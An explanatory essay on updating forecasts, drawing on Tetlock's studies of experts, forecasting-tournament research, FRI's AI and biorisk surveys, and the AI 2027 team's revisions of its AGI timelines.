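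The same answers can look like a slight overreaction or an underreaction, depending on whether we trust the conditional or the unconditional forecasts. Imagining a trial in which AI helps novices may have made people think harder about that danger than a plain question about 2028 did. Group medians can also be inconsistent even when each person's forecasts are consistent, as the section on calculation showed. FRI could check this by comparing each person's conditional forecast with their later answer.

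The forecasts for a repeat of the trial would allow a cleaner test. FRI asked participants to imagine that the trial was run again in 2026 with newer models, and that 25% of novices in the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% in the internet group. This fivefold difference roughly doubled the median forecast of an outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a trial of the same size, about 19 people would succeed in the AI group and four in the internet group, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

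A 25% success rate with AI would surprise the forecasters. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If a repeat finds 25%, FRI can ask the same people for new forecasts and see whether they move to 0.7%, as they said they would.

### A condition that came true and a forecast that didn't rise

In a 2025 biorisk study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI had done so by April 2025, which should have raised people's fears. But the panel that FRI later assembled for the Active Site trial started at 0.3%, and the trial then lowered people's fears.

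If the second panel had held the first panel's views and applied them, it would have started near 1.5%. The later question also counts outbreaks that kill fewer people but do $1 trillion of damage, so its answer should be slightly higher, which makes the gap harder to explain. But the comparison can't show that anyone underreacted, because the two panels contained different people. The second panel might have said 0.06% a year earlier and then raised its forecast fivefold.

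There are other innocent explanations for the gap. Some of the later panel may not have known about the virology result, or may have doubted its significance. People who imagined AI matching virologists may have pictured a far more capable system than o3. Companies had also been adding safeguards, but these would explain the gap only if they cancelled the entire increase.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by surveying the original 46 experts and 22 generalists again with the original wording. They would remind a random half of the group about the virology result before asking everyone for a forecast. They would then ask everyone whether they accept that AI has met the condition, what they would forecast if it hadn't, and what else has changed their minds since.

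| Explanation | What the survey would find |
|---|---|
| The two panels had different views | The original experts are now near 1.5% |
| People didn't know about the result | Those who get the reminder give higher forecasts |
| The result means less than people had imagined | They now give a lower conditional forecast for the same test score, and can say why |
| Safeguards or other news offset it | They would be well below 0.3% if AI had not matched the virologists |
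| Underreaction | They accept the result, stand by 1.5% and name no offsetting news, but still answer about 0.3% |

Forecasters may already know the result, because FRI published it with the study. If most of them do, reminding them of it would be a weak test. Asking what they would forecast without the result is more useful, because a comparison of two panels doesn't provide that counterfactual forecast.

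### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The best evidence that people move less than they should comes from Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. According to Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the study covered 284 experts and 28,000 predictions between 1984 and 2003. Part of it tested how experts changed their minds. Before an outcome was known, they stated how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Afterward, Tetlock asked how confident they were in their view now. He used Bayes' rule to calculate from each expert's earlier answers how confident they should have been.

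Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who draw on many. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%, as Collins reports, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. When experts turned out to be right, however, hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes 60%, according to Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book.

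Foxes therefore discounted good and bad news about equally, while hedgehogs accepted most of the good news and little of the bad. To see the effect over time, suppose three experts are each 80% confident in their view. They first see an event that was three times as likely under the rival view (60% against 20%), then one that was three times as likely under their own. The two events cancel out, so the experts should finish at 80%. The table applies Tetlock's percentages to the change in probability at each step.

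| Confidence in own view | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the miss | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| After the hit | 80% | 78% | 87% |

The hedgehog has learned nothing on balance and is more confident than before. Over a run of mixed results, that confidence keeps growing.

The prescribed move is only as accurate as the probabilities experts gave at the start. An expert who says an outcome has a 20% chance on their own view, while privately thinking it closer to 40%, has promised too large a move, and a smaller one may be right. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, also notes that experts nearly always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct, and that few considered rival views unprompted. In the example, an expert 80% sure of a view should give the first event a 28% chance (80% × 20% + 20% × 60%), but one who forgets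 the rival view would say 20%. These errors don't explain why hedgehogs moved so much further after good news than after bad.

### "Almost right" and "off on timing"

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their misses. LeCompte lists seven defences, all of which can be fair in some circumstances.

| Defence | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The test of the forecast was flawed | The forecast had a stated condition that never came true |
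| An improbable shock intervened | The shock was equally likely on the forecaster's view and the rival one |
| It almost happened | A near miss was likelier on the forecaster's view than on the rival one |
| Right, but at the wrong time | The forecaster had given later dates a substantial probability |
| The future is unpredictable | The original forecast was suitably cautious |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecaster is defending a precaution and not a belief |
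| It was bad luck | Misses are about as common as the forecaster's probabilities imply |

Forecasters with a fair reason to update less than they said they would should usually still update somewhat. For example, a forecaster might give AI a 70% chance of causing a certain kind of incident by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance of ever causing one. If 2027 ends without the incident, 30 points of the original probability remain, of which 20 are for a later incident and 10 are for none. The forecaster may say that the incident is just late, but their probability that it will ever happen should fall from 90% to 20/30, or about 67%.

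A forecaster's claim of bad luck is hard to refute in a single case but easy to check over many. In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes Tetlock's 1999 article on the experts' reasoning in Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Across the study's predictions, experts who were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time, a shortfall too large for luck to explain over many forecasts.

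Some forecasters who had expected the Soviet Union to survive said they were almost right, because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved communism. That is reasonable, but it also implies that those who forecast a collapse were almost wrong, and Caplan reports that experts whose forecasts came true very rarely admitted this. Tetlock found the same double standard when he asked experts how they would react to newly discovered historical evidence and randomly varied which side it favoured. The experts looked hard for flaws only when they disliked the conclusion.

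Given this double standard, a forecaster can check a defence by asking whether they would accept it from someone on the other side, and whether they would have raised the same objection if the result had gone their way. LeCompte reports that giving partial credit for near misses improved the hedgehogs' scores, since they had more misses to excuse, but that only implausibly large credits closed the gap with the foxes.

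The fairest defence for people who expected AI to help novices in the Active Site trial is that few participants succeeded, which limits what the trial could detect about AI's effect. They can also say that participants used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues weaken this defence by finding that neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. A third defence is that newer models are better, which is a good reason to expect a different result next time but doesn't excuse a wrong forecast about the models of 2025.

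Active Site reports that the AI group did better on 16 of the 17 steps it tracked, so sceptics who expected no benefit at all should also revise their view somewhat.

### Writing the intended update down

Forecasters can run the same test on themselves. With each conditional forecast, they can record their current forecast, the kind of event they are picturing, the forecast they plan to move to if it happens, and anything that would justify a smaller move. For a repeat of the Active Site trial, the entry might read "now 0.2%; 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeed with AI and one in twenty without it; a smaller rise if the public can't use the model".

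Suppose the trial finds exactly that, and the forecaster feels that 0.4% is about right. They now have to explain why this is 0.3 percentage points below their conditional forecast of 0.7%. The researchers may have used an unreleased model, which the note had allowed for. A new law on screening DNA orders may have reduced the risk in the meantime, in which case the forecaster should estimate how much of the difference it accounts for. Or the 0.7% may have been a careless guess. The forecaster can change their mind about it, but should then recheck the other conditional forecasts they wrote that day, which may be just as careless.

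If no reason holds up, the forecaster should move to 0.7%. The number written beforehand has an advantage over the later feeling because the forecaster wrote it before knowing whose side the result would favour.

A single departure from the plan proves little, so forecasters can learn more by keeping their explanations and reading them together after ten or twenty events. Good reasons should sometimes justify a larger update than planned and sometimes a smaller one. A forecaster who always finds reasons to shrink the updates that go against their view, and never to shrink those that support it, is behaving like Tetlock's hedgehogs.

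Organizations can do the same with decisions. METR recommends that AI companies consider in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards, and build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. A company that waits for the result before choosing the threshold can use any of the seven defences to explain why the result doesn't count.

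## How large and how frequent the later revisions should be

After reacting to a surprise, forecasters have to deal with months of smaller news, such as new test results, corrections to the first reports, company statements and bills in Congress. The best evidence on how often to revise a forecast, and by how much, comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), analysed over 400,000 of the project's forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions.

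### The habits of accurate forecasters

The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The researchers measured each person's habits on half the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that a lucky run on one set of questions couldn't create the pattern.

The average person made two forecasts per question, an initial one and one revision, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points at a time. The table splits the 515 people at the median for each habit and gives their Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

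| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| Infrequent | 0.394 | 0.432 |

People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started out no better than anyone else, but they followed the news more closely and their last forecasts were more accurate. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly lower accuracy, so checking a forecast often doesn't help someone who never changes it.

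Small updates were mostly a sign that the first forecast was good, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising people to make them. To test whether smaller revisions would help, they recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller, then scored the last forecast on each question. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the average score by 0.3%, while making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

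A randomized part of the study supports this. About half of the participants had an hour of training in base rates and combining sources, with no advice to make small revisions. Their revisions were 12% smaller on average than those of untrained participants, and their forecasts were more accurate. One likely reason is that a forecaster who starts from a base rate has less to correct later.

The study's questions mostly concerned situations that developed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that the results might not apply where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where data are released in a few very informative steps. AI news includes both gradual and sudden changes. Most weeks bring slightly better benchmark scores, but occasionally a single evaluation justifies a large revision.

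### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revised their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. They gave 500 people a problem with two equally likely answers and one clue, and varied the clue's reliability across 16 levels. People treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were. The switch from revising too much to revising too little came at clues that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

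The researchers fitted a curve to these answers. When the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio is S, people on average behave as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table shows where someone who starts at 50% would end up according to this curve.

| True likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 91% | 84% |

A laboratory puzzle offers little reward for accuracy, so Augenblick and colleagues also examined 5 million transactions on a sports betting market and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news was less informative, and too little near the end, when news was more informative.

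These results are compatible with the tournament findings. Atanasov and colleagues compared people with one another, on questions where most news was weak and the right revision was usually small, whereas Augenblick and colleagues compared people with the correct answer. A good forecaster can make many small revisions in ordinary weeks and a very large one when strong evidence arrives.

Taking small steps after strong evidence is a mistake even if the forecaster eventually arrives at the right number. In the tree from the section on calculation, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 raised the probability of a capability jump from 10% to 80%. A forecaster who moves five points a week would take 14 weeks to get there. Throughout that time they would expect their forecast to rise even without further news, which breaks the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible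 forecasts.

For a question about 2040 or 2100, most AI news is weak evidence, so overreacting is usually a greater risk than underreacting. In another part of the experiment, people who could buy clues bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A forecaster makes a similar choice by reading fifty posts about a new model and skipping the one careful evaluation of it.

### Testing a record for too much movement

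Nobody can say exactly what the right forecast was on a given day, but it is still possible to test whether people change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be learning something. They define two quantities for a series of forecasts:

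- Movement is the sum of the squared changes.
- Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

If someone updates correctly, the expected movement of their forecast, measured as the sum of its squared changes, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a person forecasts whether two coin tosses will both be heads. The initial probability is 25%, so the uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16, and falls to zero once the result is known. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 3/16.

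The rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). For someone who updates correctly, p is the average of the possible values of q, so this difference averages zero.

Another forecaster goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30%, and up to 60% again. Each change is 0.3, so the total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Uncertainty has risen from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so after all that movement the forecaster is slightly less certain than at the start.

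One series like this doesn't prove that the forecaster is updating incorrectly, though it looks bad. The two quantities have to match only on average, and the forecaster may have received three strong pieces of conflicting evidence. Someone who updates correctly can have up to a 50% chance of going from 30% to 60%, and up to a 57% chance of going from 60% back to 30%, so the whole path can have a probability as high as one in seven.

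Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much a single series of forecasts must move before it counts as evidence of a mistake. Someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 5, and a more careful argument lowers that limit to 2.69. By the simpler method, the limit for someone who starts at 30% is 0.21 / 0.05, or 4.2, which would take 47 swings of 30 points to reach. A single series with very little movement can never show a mistake, because there may have been no news.

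The test works much better on many forecasts together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions from the period of the IARPA tournament, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test and found that the excess movement came mainly from people who made large revisions. The excess averaged 0.074 per question for people who made large revisions and 0.006 for people who made small ones.

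This can be consistent with the simulation, in which slightly larger revisions would have helped, because the simulation scored only the last forecast, while the movement test counts every change along the way. For example, a forecaster who swings between 50% and 80% on events that nearly always happen moves too much and still ends with a forecast that is too low.

The movement test doesn't need an outcome, so researchers can already apply it to forecasts about 2100. It is weak for small probabilities, though. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the standard version only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A change from 10% to 25% adds 0.0225, so it would take 134 such changes to reach 3. One person's catastrophe forecasts will probably never provide enough data. A large panel's might, but people who all react to the same news don't provide independent evidence.

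### When a forecast can drift

Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the averaging rule allows a forecast to move in a predictable direction, as long as a rarer move the other way is larger. Lewis is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". A fall from 10% to 9% to 8% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster should have gone straight to 8%.

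Questions with a deadline are the clearest case. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a certain AI incident happens within a year, and thinks it is equally likely to happen in any month that begins without one. There is a 2.9% chance of an incident in the first month, which would raise the forecast to 100%. Otherwise, the forecast should fall to 27.9%. The forecaster can be 97% sure that next month's forecast will be lower, even though the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30%. Leaving the forecast at 30% as months pass without an incident would be a mistake.

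Drift can also be rational without a deadline. In Lewis's example, someone gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Because he is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably be good for him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, while bad news, being more surprising, would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average revised forecast is still 60%.

Forecasts of a date need extra care because people usually report the median, and the averaging rule doesn't always hold for medians. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it will always put the median about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median date a year later, even though the person's view of AI hasn't changed.

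Drift is a mistake when it breaks the averaging rule. Carlsmith argues that people who expect to see advanced AI up close, and can already tell that it will make them more worried about AI risk, should be more worried now. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% today. They think there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. If it can, they would put the risk at 20%, and if it can't, at 5%. The average is 17%, so either the 10% is too low or one of the other numbers is wrong. For example, the 20% may reflect how alarmed they would feel at that moment rather than how much they would have learned about the risk.

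People who moved early can misread drift too. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening. The consensus forecast is 90%, an overconfident forecaster gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. In those nine cases, the consensus moves towards the overconfident forecaster, who seems to have been ahead. But that forecaster's Brier score is worse, at 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus. Someone forecasting AI who has seen opinion move towards their view several times needs a scored record before claiming to be better than the consensus.

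### How the *AI 2027* team changed its dates

The *AI 2027* team has published its revisions and the reasons for them. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, as listed in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI roughly as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at almost all mental work.

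| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's July revision followed corrections to the team's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The November revision followed early results from a new model. Fixing an error in a model is a good reason to change a forecast, but it doesn't mean AI progress has slowed.

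Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved more than two years later. On the steady-chance assumption used above, only nine months of that shift would have come from time passing without AGI.

Some newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the team's old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output or Kokotajlo's new median. Medians can also exaggerate a change of mind. A forecaster who gives each year around the median a 3% chance can shift the median by four years by moving only 12 percentage points of probability from before the new median to after it. Tracking the probability of AGI by a fixed date is more informative.

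In 2026 the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The April post gives four reasons:

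- METR had released a new version of its "time horizon" measure, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete.
- The team had added results for newly tested models.
- Kokotajlo had cut the estimated time for the horizon to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut it to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

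The first three reasons all depend on METR's measure, so they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. The fourth is a judgement about one model, and it matters a great deal because needing a horizon of one year instead of three removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

The team also compares events with its scenario, which is a convenient way to make regular small revisions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later changed this to about 75%. By August, the team's forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, although it had added two new methods of estimating them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

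In November the team made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They also revised their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the team, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

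We would expect a small revision in August and a large one in November from people who match their updates to the strength of the evidence. But the November revision depends heavily on one estimate from METR, which would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Anyone who adopts the new dates should write down how far they would move back toward their old dates if METR lowered its estimate to 1.3.

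The November forecast is also conditional, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and gives a slowdown a 30% chance. Their overall forecast for 2027 should be 45%.

The reversal between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that the team was careless. A handful of revisions from two people is too few to fail the movement test, and the 2026 revisions were predictable in 2025 only if someone had a reason at the time to expect them.

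### Asking the same people nine months later

LEAP provides a broader check. The question FRI repeated in the eighth wave was about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

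The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves.

| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Some respondents changed their answers by more than these small averages. About 15% of the 264 respondents went up by more than a full level and 11% went down by more than one, so many of the biggest changes cancelled out. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Some of these changes are probably noise, because people rarely give the same answer to a vague question twice.

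Without conditional forecasts from 2025 to compare them with, nobody can tell from these figures whether the panel moved too little.

In the same survey, a strong piece of news arrived while people were still answering. FRI asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

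The size of the revision should have depended on why the result came so early. The forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling about every seven months. If Mythos was an early release and the trend hadn't changed, 3.5 hours was still reasonable. If progress had jumped ahead and then continued at the old rate, the forecast should have risen to nearly 7 hours. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted in April, it would have been about 12 hours. A superforecaster who found the first two explanations equally plausible might have settled on about 5 hours, which is a large revision for one result.

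The experts should also have rechecked their longer forecast, which gave a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks. Combined with their 3.4-hour forecast, this implies that the record would more than double in eight months of 2026 and then take at least three years to more than double again. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have expected a slowdown, but the early Mythos result makes that expectation harder to defend.

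The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights from the next two waves don't include another repeated question. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, covers the benefits of AI. But the ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), shows why revising forecasts on a fixed schedule isn't enough. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria because the models were already out, but it was evidence that the government would intervene, and forecasters should have taken it into account without waiting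 for another survey.

The ninth wave also helps forecasters judge how large later revisions to forecasts of harm should be. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds both views and moves ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should add 0.8 points to their forecast of catastrophe. A month of impressive benchmark scores might justify moving two points, which would add less than 0.2 points.
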